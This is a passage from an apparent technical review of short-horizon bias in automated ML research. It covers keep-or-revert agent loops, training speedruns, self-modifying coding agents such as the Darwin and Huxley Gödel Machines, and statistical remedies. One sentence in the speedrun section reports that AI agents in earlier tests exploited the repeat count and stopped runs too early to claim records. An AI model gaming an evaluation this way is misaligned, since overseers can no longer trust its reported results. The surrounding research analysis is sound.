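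The penalty for a larger model shrank with longer training and eventually became an advantage. Chavarro Polania also compared two models whose width was 64 times their depth, an eight-layer model with 50 million parameters and a six-layer model with 26 million. Averaged over five seeds, the larger model was worse by 0.117 after two minutes and by 0.019 after five, and the two were level after ten.

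The study also included a simple keep-if-better search with 20 trials of ten minutes each. Its winner had six layers, the smaller batch size and 40 million parameters. The next table follows that winner and the 50-million-parameter model through longer runs on the same machine:

| Run length | Winner of the ten-minute search | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.090 | 1.096 |
| 60 minutes | 0.982 | 0.975 |
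| 12 hours | 0.941 | 0.926 |
| 24 hours | 0.939 | 0.923 |

The search winner's lead at ten minutes may be luck, because its score of 1.090 was the best of a whole search. The larger model's later lead is more reliable. At 60 minutes, all four of its runs beat all four of the winner's. The result was the same at 12 and 24 hours, though with only two runs of each. The larger model also used a higher learning rate, so its size may not explain the whole difference.

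Random search showed the same bias. Chavarro Polania drew five sets of 16 random configurations and trained each configuration for ten minutes. The best configuration in every set had six layers and the smaller batch size. A better search method would not remove this bias because it comes from the length of the trial, as it did for the perfect tuner in the noisy quadratic model.

The crossing point depended on the machine, though. On a second computer with a different graphics processor, the larger model already led after ten minutes, so a ten-minute search there might have found it.

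A follow-up study took more recipes through several stages. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, trained 12 recipes for five and ten minutes on both machines, then continued with fewer and fewer of them. These are the average scores of the three that reached 12 hours:

| Recipe | Parameters | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight narrow layers | 33 million | 1.111 | 1.007 | 0.965 |
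| Six wide layers | 40 million | 1.129 | 1.004 | 0.951 |
| Eight wide layers | 50 million | 1.123 | 0.988 | 0.932 |

The leader at ten minutes finished last, and choosing it would have left a horizon regret of 0.033 among these three. The eventual winner was fourth after ten minutes and stayed in the experiment because its place had been reserved in advance. Each average covers four runs, with different seeds at each stage, so noise may have contributed to the changes in order. But the largest model came first in all four runs at 60 minutes and again at 12 hours.

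The amount of training data helps explain the reversal. The largest model trained on 0.4 tokens per parameter in two minutes and on 145 in 12 hours. The Chinchilla ratio is about 20, so the shortest trials compared models that had hardly begun to train. The smaller models processed more tokens at every stage, but by 12 hours that no longer made up for their size.

#### Five minutes against two hours

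Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, compared short and long runs of a wider range of architectures. The study ran 3,106 experiments, using an autoresearch-style loop and random search, on English text, proteins, and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, and each search trial trained a model of about 9 million parameters for five minutes.

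Wijaya checked whether five minutes was enough by training 20 randomly sampled architectures on the molecule data for five minutes and for two hours. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.54. Wijaya concludes that five-minute runs can identify large improvements but may misrank similar architectures.

This check left out the edits that the agent kept, and it did not cover text or proteins. It also does not show what lowered the correlation. The architectures had three to eight layers and widths from 128 to 512, so larger models may have caught up in the longer runs. Some models may also have overfitted. Five minutes of training covers the molecule data about three times, which implies about 70 times in two hours, although the study varied how it wrote each molecule to make the data less repetitive. Seed noise would also lower the correlation.

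The study's main findings therefore apply to five-minute training. On English text, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the agent's improvement over the default script. On molecules, an agent that could change only hyperparameters reached 0.581 bits per byte, while the agent with full freedom reached 0.586. This difference is small enough that it might not hold after two hours of training.

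Wijaya also found that all 41 of the agent's architectural innovations worked on all three kinds of data, with less than 1% degradation. This tested transfer between datasets at the same run length, so it is not evidence for or against short-horizon bias. The 1% threshold is also loose, since the full search improved the score on molecules by only 1.7%.

### How kept edits build on one another

In a keep-or-revert loop, each kept edit becomes part of the baseline for the next, so one mistake can lead to others. In this invented example, the agent first halves the batch size and then adjusts the learning rate to suit the smaller batch:

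| Script | Loss after 5 minutes | Loss after a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Smaller batch | 3.46 | 3.02 |
| Smaller batch and new learning rate | 3.44 | 3.01 |
| Original batch and new learning rate | 3.52 | 3.03 |

The agent keeps both edits, although the original script reaches the lowest loss in a long run. Undoing just one edit and testing the result in a long run would not reveal the mistake, because restoring only the original batch size raises the loss from 3.01 to 3.03, and restoring only the original learning rate raises it to 3.02.

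Settings in real training scripts interact. In a separate set of 64 short runs, all with the same batch size, Chavarro Polania found that making the network deeper did more harm when it was also wide. An agent that has already accepted a narrow network will therefore see less harm from extra layers than one that has kept a wide network.

Longer trials alone would not fix this problem. A loop that accepts only immediate improvements chooses edits greedily, however long its trials are. Short trials also bias the choice toward edits that help early in training.

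Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, studied such a loop for ten weeks. One agent tried about 100 successive changes to an image classifier, using roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. It kept each change that improved accuracy and discarded the rest. A single early change produced 21 of the 27 percentage points gained on CIFAR-10. Later gains were small, and the share of successful changes fell from 36% in the first phase to 12% in the last.

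Safdar and Saadeldin describe the commit-or-discard rule as equivalent to greedy hill-climbing. In the later phases, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to an abandoned design, even during long periods without progress. After it adopted a new attention block late in the project, its next five proposals were variations on that block, and all five failed. In its notes from this period, the agent repeatedly recommended a fundamentally different approach but then proposed another variation.

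They attribute most of this greediness to the rule and some to the agent, which became cautious after bold ideas failed. This split is their judgement, since they ran only one agent under one rule and couldn't measure the two effects separately.

When the project moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of image, and from a model of 6 million parameters to one of 22 million, the agent had to reverse several earlier decisions:

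| Setting | Smaller model, CIFAR-10 | Larger model, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | Removing it gained 0.68 points | Adding it gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing (training towards less certain answers) | Removing it gained 0.13 | Adding it gained 0.30 |
| Drop-path (randomly skipping parts of the network) | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it lost 0.60 |

All three settings are forms of regularization, and the agent had first chosen less of each. Short trials would also favor too little regularization, but these reversals are not evidence of short-horizon bias. The dataset and the model size changed together, and Safdar and Saadeldin note that the number of training epochs also differed between phases, so the effect of run length can't be separated from the effect of scale. The agent rechecked its old settings only after a person told it to.

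The agent's final champion reached 77.91% accuracy on ImageNet after 100 epochs, 0.26 points more than the design it replaced, but it also had 20% more parameters. The older design gained another 1.35 points when the team trained it for 300 epochs. They did not train the champion for 300 epochs because they judged that the result would not change their conclusions about the agent's behaviour, so it is unknown whether its small lead would have lasted.

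### Edits that still helped on a larger model

Karpathy's own use of autoresearch provides the most favourable evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved the training of a small language model. Applied together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster.

Nanochat is Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models cheaply. Its *Leaderboard* tracks how long eight H100 graphics processors need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. A private version of autoresearch found edits to the training code using a 12-layer model, and Karpathy recorded on the leaderboard that they cut the training time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

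The comparison used complete training runs. Five runs with the edits averaged 0.269 on a collection of 22 benchmarks, well above GPT-2's score of 0.257. Karpathy could have shortened the training further and still beaten that score, but he chose to stop where the validation loss was just below the previous record's (0.71808 compared with 0.71854). If the edits left the number of parameters unchanged, the new runs used about 8% fewer tokens, and faster processing accounts for the rest of the saving.

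So edits selected on a small model can help a larger one in a run of nearly two hours. The result is weaker evidence about the evaluation horizon. The leaderboard does not give the length of the 12-layer trials, which may have been longer than five minutes. It also reports only the combined effect of the edits, so a few may have been useless or harmful on the larger model. Even though the edited script beat the old one, the horizon regret may not have been small, because some of the 680 rejected changes might have helped the 24-layer model more than the 20 the agent kept.

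In an earlier entry, a batch size of half a million tokens, which had worked well with 12 layers, was too small with 26. Doubling it, while training on slightly less data, cut the training time by about 5%. The larger model also trained on more tokens, so either its size or the length of the run could explain why it needed a larger batch. Karpathy then had nanochat calculate the batch size from the number of layers. The autoresearch edits came a month later, so this rule may have prevented the same batch-size mistake.

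### Records that count only complete runs

The outer loop can also accept an improvement only after the agent has shown it in a complete run. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models at a speedrun with this rule. The task was to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest attempts lasted more than a week.

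To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe from start to finish eight times, on seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, which left roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect tightened the rules after agents in earlier tests exploited the number of repeats and stopped runs much too early.

The best results came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 2,726 steps, and Claude Opus 5, with 2,920. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting script and the human record. The winning edits included better preconditioning, limits on the size of weights and updates, weight averaging near the end of training, and schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer. Wu and colleagues' experiments showed that a tuner that evaluates only a few steps ahead would reject such schedules. But Prime Intellect did not run a comparison group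 of agents scored on short runs, so the rule's effect on which edits the agents kept is unknown.

The models found similar ideas, and their results depended more on how they tested those ideas. Weaker models gave up on a family of ideas after testing it on one seed, or blamed an idea for a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds before running eight. In 42 attempts, the agent discovered that two runs with the same seed differed less than runs with different seeds, so comparing recipes on a shared seed could reveal smaller improvements.

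The stronger models also revisited earlier decisions, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Opus 5 returned to Adam's β₂ setting after other parts of the recipe had changed, and this time the adjustment produced a new record. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, removed two mechanisms that had contributed to its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

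Retesting helps because edits in a keep-or-revert loop interact. In an earlier speedrun experiment, Prime Intellect had agents remove components from their finished recipes one at a time. The most thorough case, which also included retuning some hyperparameters, improved the record by about 20 steps because some of the components the agent had kept were harmful.

Even a complete speedrun is a small experiment, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the winning methods would work at larger scales. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a related competition that counts training time instead of steps. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Every record required reaching the target loss, so the score was valid for the competition. But a change that saves time in a run of less than two minutes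 may not help in a run of several weeks.

Some speedrun ideas have worked at much larger scales. The Muon optimizer first appeared in the competition, and developers later used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large language models from China. METR cites research which found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, and it expects that tricks which help only small models will not transfer. However, Wen and colleagues found that Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank as models grew.

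METR counted four records credited partly to AI agents and classed all of them as shallow or moderate improvements. One raised the minimum learning rate and started training on short sequences. These records are weak evidence of what agents can do alone, because a person is also credited on each one and the ideas may already have been in the agents' training data. The competition's history also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many useful edits the agents discarded because of a poor early score.

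## Agents that modify themselves

A self-modifying agent edits its own program, whereas the agents in the previous section edit code that trains another model. The edited agent then makes the next edit, so the horizon is measured in generations. A version that solves more tasks now may produce worse successors than one that solves fewer.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes an ideal solution, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help in the long run. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so the systems below rely on test scores.

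### An archive of earlier versions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent from a language model and a Python program that supplies its tools, prompts and working procedure. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
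4. The system tests this child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The child does not have to beat its parent. Nothing leaves the archive either, whereas population-based training overwrites its losers.

Strong agents are more likely to become parents, but agents with few children also get a bonus. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up discussed below, give a formula for a very similar rule. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

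1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − m))) · 1 / (1 + n),

where s is the share of tasks it solves, m the average share for the three best agents, and n the number of its working children. Suppose the three best agents solve 50%, 45% and 40% of the tasks. If the first already has four children and the third has none, their weights are 0.12 and 0.38, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent. A rule that keeps only the best agent would never choose it.

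The first agent solved 20% of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents. A keep-or-revert loop would have discarded both, though it might have found a good agent another way.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested a version without an archive, which did worse. But that version always continued from the latest working agent, good or bad, so the test does not compare keeping an archive with keeping only the best agent.

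### Scoring an agent by its descendants

An archive makes the search less greedy, but the Darwin Gödel Machine still uses an agent's own score to judge how promising it is as a parent. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that this score is only weakly related to how well the agent's descendants do. They propose judging an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

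Their measure, clade-level metaproductivity (CMP), is the expected performance of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)].

U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and the maximum runs over a and all its descendants in the final family tree. The expectation covers the ways the rest of the search could go, so CMP depends on the remaining budget and on how the search uses it. This version assumes that the search can identify its best agent at the end, while the general definition uses whichever agent the search would actually select.

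Nobody knows the true CMP during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP(a) = S / (S + F),

where S and F are the total successes and failures of all agents in the clade. This is an average, while the definition asks for the best descendant. To bring the two closer, the system tests promising agents more often, which gives them more weight. For a new agent without children, the estimate is simply its own score.

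#### How the estimate steers the search

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent as soon as it is created, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine at each step either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on a single task. It creates one whenever the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this gives about 55 agents.

To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for every agent from the distribution

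Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

and picks the agent with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. The draws vary widely for clades with few tests, so these still get a chance, and cluster around the average for clades with many. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains of it, so the choice becomes less random towards the end. The system chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only each agent's own successes and failures.

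Here is an invented family tree in which every agent has attempted 20 tasks:

| Agent | Parent | Own score | Score of the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First agent | 12/20 (60%) | 32/60 (53%) |
| B | First agent | 10/20 (50%) | 37/60 (62%) |
| A1 | A | 11/20 (55%) | 11/20 (55%) |
| A2 | A | 9/20 (45%) | 9/20 (45%) |
| B1 | B | 13/20 (65%) | 13/20 (65%) |
| B2 | B | 14/20 (70%) | 14/20 (70%) |

A scores higher than B, but both of A's children score lower than A, and both of B's children score higher than A. A search that kept only A after the first generation would end with a score of 60% instead of 70%.

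Before the grandchildren exist, the Huxley-Gödel Machine also favors A, whose draw beats B's about 73% of the time when τ is 1. Once it has tested the grandchildren, B's draw beats A's about 82% of the time, and more than 99% if only a tenth of the budget remains. B2 would often beat both, but the comparison between A and B matters when the search returns to an older agent for another child.

The clade's score is also less noisy because it uses 60 tests instead of 20. Some of its advantage over an agent's own score may therefore come from more data rather than a longer horizon.

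#### How well the estimate predicts descendants

Wang and colleagues checked the estimate on finished searches by correlating the measure each system uses to choose parents with the highest score among each agent's descendants. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always modifies the best-scoring agent so far. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The weighted correlations give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more tests.

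| System and measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform. The clade score is a better predictor, though only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench comparison. To avoid using the outcome to predict itself, the researchers excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant. Other branches exist only after an agent has had several children, so the high correlations do not apply to new agents. Each system's figures also come from its own family tree, and some trees may be more predictable than others.

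#### Benchmark results and compute

All three systems started from the same agent with a budget of 800 tests. The SWE-bench figures are for a sample of 60 tasks:

| System | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

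The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be due to chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's small lead over SICA could easily be due to chance too. That is the closest comparison here between keeping an archive of agents and keeping only the best one. SICA also broke down after 360 tests on SWE-bench.

The saving in compute is much larger. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine also starts a new job as soon as a processor is free, so the saving is not evidence that it chooses better parents.

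A longer search used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. It raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% with the same language model, GPT-5 mini. The improvement carried over to tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, where the new agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%. The new agent's result was about the same as the 39.6% solved by the leading human-designed agent with the same model.

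#### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, under these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test takes place or what happened before it.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.
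- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget, and the machine has full knowledge of how performance is measured.

The Gödel machine chooses only between the current agent and its newest child, and cannot return to older versions. Every agent it can still reach is therefore in the chosen agent's clade, so CMP is exactly the value of the choice. The theorem does not cover the estimate of CMP, which could be far from the true value.

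#### Better parents and better edits

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the clade-based selection of parents but gave the agent more evidence for each edit, such as its attempts at two different tasks or another lineage's attempt at the same task. With 200 tests and 24 self-modifications for each system, it raised a Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%.

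Liu and colleagues then tested the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. On a sample of its tasks, the starting agent solved 16.7%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent 13.3% and their own agent 26.7%. A clade is scored on the same benchmark as an individual agent, so looking further ahead does not stop a lineage from specialising in that benchmark. Liu and colleagues used few seeds and acknowledge that the results could vary between runs.

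### When the improvement procedure can change too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written prompt turns test logs into instructions for the next edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this procedure also editable in their hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

This makes the horizon problem harder. An edit that improves only the meta agent doesn't raise the hyperagent's own task score, because the benefit appears in its descendants. The system selects parents by their own scores and number of children, so the edit gets no credit at first. It can still survive because the archive keeps every working version.

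Even so, editable meta agents helped on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, the median test scores over five runs were 0.71 for paper prediction and 0.37 for reward writing, compared with 0.00 and 0.21 when the meta agent stayed fixed. Part of the gain on paper prediction came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent failed to do. On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

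The researchers measured meta agents separately by freezing each one, giving it 50 rounds to improve a task agent, and recording the gain in test score. The task was now grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Some of the meta agents came from the earlier runs on papers and robots, where the researchers had chosen them by their descendants' gains, giving less weight to later generations.

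| Meta agent | Task agent | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 |
| Initial | From earlier runs | 0.10 |
| From earlier runs | Initial | 0.62 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 |

Both kinds of task agent started with a median score of zero, so no one could tell from those scores which combinations would improve. The better meta agents had added records of past results and notes on which changes had failed.

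The advantage may not last. In a 200-round experiment, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The meta agents could also change during this experiment, so the new ones had a chance to catch up.

In another experiment, the hyperagents could rewrite the rule for selecting parents, which was random at first. They repeatedly wrote standard rules that balance strong agents against little-explored ones. With these rules, the average test score on papers and robots was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random selection and 0.53 for the hand-written rule, but these differences were not significant either. A hyperagent's score does not depend on how well its selection rule works, so the search could not directly select for good rules.

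The hyperagents could not change the tests, the language model or the number of rounds. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause.

### Changing the model's weights

The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines and the hyperagents change only the code around a language model, whose weights stay fixed. If they rewrote the model's training code instead, each child would need a training run before it could be tested. The search could then be short-sighted both by judging children after too short a run and by looking too few generations ahead.

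In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to update their own weights by writing "self-edits", which contain data and sometimes the settings for fine-tuning. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A program fine-tunes the model on these statements, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing the passage again.

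The basic reward is 1 if the update improves the model's performance on the task and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded self-edits more likely. For each passage, the researchers generated five self-edits and rewarded only the one that gave the best answers on average over three fine-tuning runs. Two rounds of this raised the model's accuracy after an update from 39.7% to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for fine-tuning on the passage alone.

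In a second experiment, the model chose the learning rate, the number of epochs and the kinds of extra training examples for visual puzzles. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. A configuration designed by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked puzzles that were solvable this way. They also discarded self-edits that needed more than 375 training steps, so the model could not learn when longer fine-tuning would help.

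The reward covers a single update, but a model that keeps learning will go through many. Suppose one style of self-edit raises accuracy on the new passage by 14 points but lowers it on every earlier passage by 2, while another raises it by 12 and lowers it by 1. The first style scores higher after one update. After eight updates, its average gain across all eight passages is 7 points, compared with 8.5 for the second.

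Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on a series of passages, one at a time, and retested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. The decline shows that the reward leaves out something important. We can't tell whether the reward also favours self-edits that cause more forgetting, because the researchers did not train a comparison model with a reward for remembering. They suggest adding a penalty for forgetting.

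*STABLE* (2025) instead checks each self-edit before it takes effect, and blocks or scales down any that would cause too much forgetting. However, the check still evaluates one update at a time.

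## Detecting and correcting the bias in automated research

Short trials can be more reliable for some kinds of edit than for others, and the point at which one recipe overtakes another can vary by machine. Anyone who runs a tuning loop therefore has to measure the bias in that particular loop. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small experiments alone cannot establish whether they predict larger ones. Measuring the bias requires running at least a few of the larger experiments too.

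### Testing the evaluation horizon

A test for short-horizon bias can follow these steps:

1. Write down the target run: its length, model size, data and hardware.
2. Draw 20 to 50 candidates at random from everything the outer loop has tried, including the edits it rejected.
3. Train each candidate at several lengths, such as 5, 15, 40 and 120 minutes, with a complete learning-rate schedule at each length and at least three seeds.
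4. Average over seeds and compute the rank correlation between each shorter length and the longest.
5. Compute the horizon regret of choosing at each shorter length.
6. For settings with a numerical value, such as the peak learning rate, find the best value at each length and see how it drifts.

The sample should include rejected edits, because accepted edits alone cannot show what was lost by selecting on short trials. Leaving out rejected edits also lowers the measured correlation. Under the normal model described below, a correlation of 0.54 over all candidates drops to roughly 0.25 among the tenth that did best in short runs.

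Each candidate must keep the same model size at every training length, so that scale cannot change the ranking. When the agent's edits change the model size, computing a second correlation among candidates of equal size helps.

The short and long runs should use different seeds, so that luck cannot carry over from one to the other. Branching the learning-rate decays off a single run takes less compute, but luck can still carry over.

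Noise also makes the regret look too large, because the lowest of several noisy long-run losses is too low on average. The tester can avoid this by using some of the long runs to pick the best candidate and the others to measure how far ahead it is.

For the drift, let x_H and x_T be the best values of a setting at the short and the long length. The slope

k = ln(x_T / x_H) / ln(T / H)

is zero if the best value does not depend on run length. Bjorck and colleagues' rule for peak learning rates in larger models corresponds to a slope of −0.32. A steady slope is good news for the tester, because it allows a correction without more long runs.

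A low correlation can come from noise as well as bias. Noise changes candidates' ranks at random, whereas bias moves candidates that share some property. The tester should therefore compare each candidate's change in rank with its number of parameters, batch size, amount of regularization and time per step. If larger models climb as the runs get longer, as they did in Chavarro Polania's experiments, the short trials are biased against them.

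With 20 candidates, three seeds and the four lengths above, the test takes 10,800 minutes, or seven and a half days on one graphics processor. The two-hour runs take up two thirds of that time.

### What a rank correlation of 0.54 means

Wijaya's comparison of five-minute and two-hour runs gave a Spearman correlation of 0.54 from 20 architectures. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

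tanh(artanh 0.54 ± 1.96/√(20 − 3)),

which runs from 0.13 to 0.79. The five-minute runs might be nearly useless or quite good. With 50 candidates and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.31 to 0.71, and with 100 it would be 0.38 to 0.67.

A simple model turns the correlation into something easier to picture. Suppose that short-run and long-run scores follow a joint normal distribution, so that both are bell-shaped and a straight line describes the relation between them. A Spearman correlation ρ then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

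r = 2 sin(πρ/6),

or 0.56 for ρ = 0.54. The chance that short and long runs put two random candidates in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which gives 69%. Guessing would give 50%. The ends of the interval, 0.13 and 0.79, correspond to 54% and 80%.

The 69% is an average over easy and hard pairs. If two candidates' short-run scores differ by d standard deviations, the chance that the long runs agree about the order is

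Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 83% for a gap of two standard deviations but only 52% for a gap of a tenth of one. Keep-or-revert loops spend much of their time on small gaps. An edited script and its parent may behave more alike in long runs than two random architectures do, though, so the figure for a real loop could be better or worse.

Part of the disagreement between short-run and long-run scores may be noise. If a share q_H of the variation in short-run scores and a share q_T of the variation in long-run scores reflect real differences between candidates, dividing the measured correlation by √(q_H · q_T) gives a rough estimate of the correlation without noise. If both shares are 80%, a measured correlation of 0.54 becomes 0.68. Both shares can be estimated by training each candidate with several seeds. The estimates also help in choosing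 between more seeds and longer trials, since only longer trials can raise the correlation above the noise-free value.

### Promoting the best short runs

The most direct remedy is to give each of the settings that did best in the short trials a long run, and choose among them by the results of those long runs. The normal model shows how much this could improve the outcome.

If 100 candidates each get a five-minute run and their scores are normally distributed, the best score will lie on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. That candidate's expected long-run score is r times as far above the mean, or 0.56 × 2.51 = 1.4 standard deviations.

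If the top ten are now promoted to two-hour runs, their average standing falls from 1.73 in the short runs to 0.56 × 1.73 = 0.97 in the long runs. Their long-run scores have a standard deviation of about 0.86, and the best of ten lies 1.54 standard deviations above their average. The winner's expected standing is therefore 0.97 + 1.54 × 0.86 = 2.3.

| Candidates given a two-hour run | Expected long-run standing of the winner | Total minutes |
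|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 500 |
| Top 5 | 2.1 | 1,100 |
| Top 10 | 2.3 | 1,700 |
| Top 20 | 2.4 | 2,900 |
| All 100, without short runs | 2.5 | 12,000 |

Promoting ten candidates to long runs gets most of the benefit of promoting all 100, in a seventh of the time. It also makes the result less sensitive to uncertainty in the correlation. Over the interval from 0.13 to 0.79, the expected standing of the short-run winner ranges from 0.3 to 2.0, while that of the best of the ten promoted candidates ranges only from 1.8 to 2.5.

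The model gives too favorable a result for two reasons. Real searches contain many broken candidates, which lower the average and make it easy for a candidate to score well above it. The long runs are also noisy, so part of the winner's 2.3 is luck. Repeating the three best long runs with three new seeds each would add 1,080 minutes and give a fairer estimate.

Some automated research projects already promote candidates from small experiments to larger ones. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes 1,773 small experiments, each training a 20-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat the baseline and passed the filters. The researchers scaled about 150 of those candidates up to 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved the best results in their comparison. This is encouraging evidence that results from small models can carry over to larger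 ones, but it doesn't measure horizon regret, because the candidates that failed the first filter never got a larger run.

Chavarro Polania tested promoting recipes in stages to longer runs. Before each stage, a written rule set the time budget and the thresholds for advancing. The rule also advanced some recipes that were not in the lead, namely a reference from earlier work and recipes whose results differed between the two machines. This kept the eventual 12-hour winner in the experiment, but one experiment cannot show how often such exceptions matter.

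#### Why a stricter short test is not enough

A cheaper idea is to demand stronger evidence from the short trials themselves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this on language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. After the first rewrite, most proposals were harmful. When most proposals are harmful, it seems sensible to require a clear gain. For independent noise, the best threshold for a single decision is

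−μ · e²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s the spread of true effects and e the noise in the measurement. If the average proposal costs 2 points and both s and e are 3 points, a measured gain should exceed 2 points before the loop accepts it.

The thresholds improved single decisions but not whole runs. With 16 questions, a rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below the simple keep-if-better rule, and a rule that confirmed each winner on a second set of questions ended 1.6 points below it. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. A conventional significance test did worse, losing 7 to 12 points on a question-classification task, because it rejected many real improvements.

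Other rules for accepting changes do better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares eight such rules for agents that reuse a benchmark. Over 30 runs, the paper's method improved the final system by an average of 7.02 percentage points, about the same as picking the best score each time (7.04). In three of those runs, 6 of the 35 changes accepted by picking the best score were false improvements, compared with none of the 10 accepted by the paper's method. A very strict statistical correction gained only 2.35 points.

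These experiments concern noise. A rule that rejects every edit whose gain was due to chance will still accept one that really improves the network after five minutes of training but makes it worse after two hours.

### Other remedies for agent loops

The remaining remedies change what an agent records, retests and keeps. The evidence for them is thinner.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
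| Labels recording the regime of each finding | A line in the log | Proposed only |
| Retesting when the regime changes | A few runs per finding | Proposed, after old settings became harmful |
| Re-ablation of accepted edits | At least one long run per edit | Tested at a single run length |
| Retained branches | Storage, and trials on older versions | Tested in population-based training |
| Reserved budget for late payoffs | A share of the long runs | Proposed only |

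#### Labels and retesting

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that an agent label each accepted change with its regime, the conditions under which the finding held. The label would include the scale, dataset, number of epochs and type of data augmentation, and the agent would automatically retest the most important changes whenever one of these is different. They have in mind the regularization settings that their agent had to reverse. For short-horizon bias, the label should also include the hardware and the number of training steps, since the amount of training done in a fixed five minutes depends on the machine.

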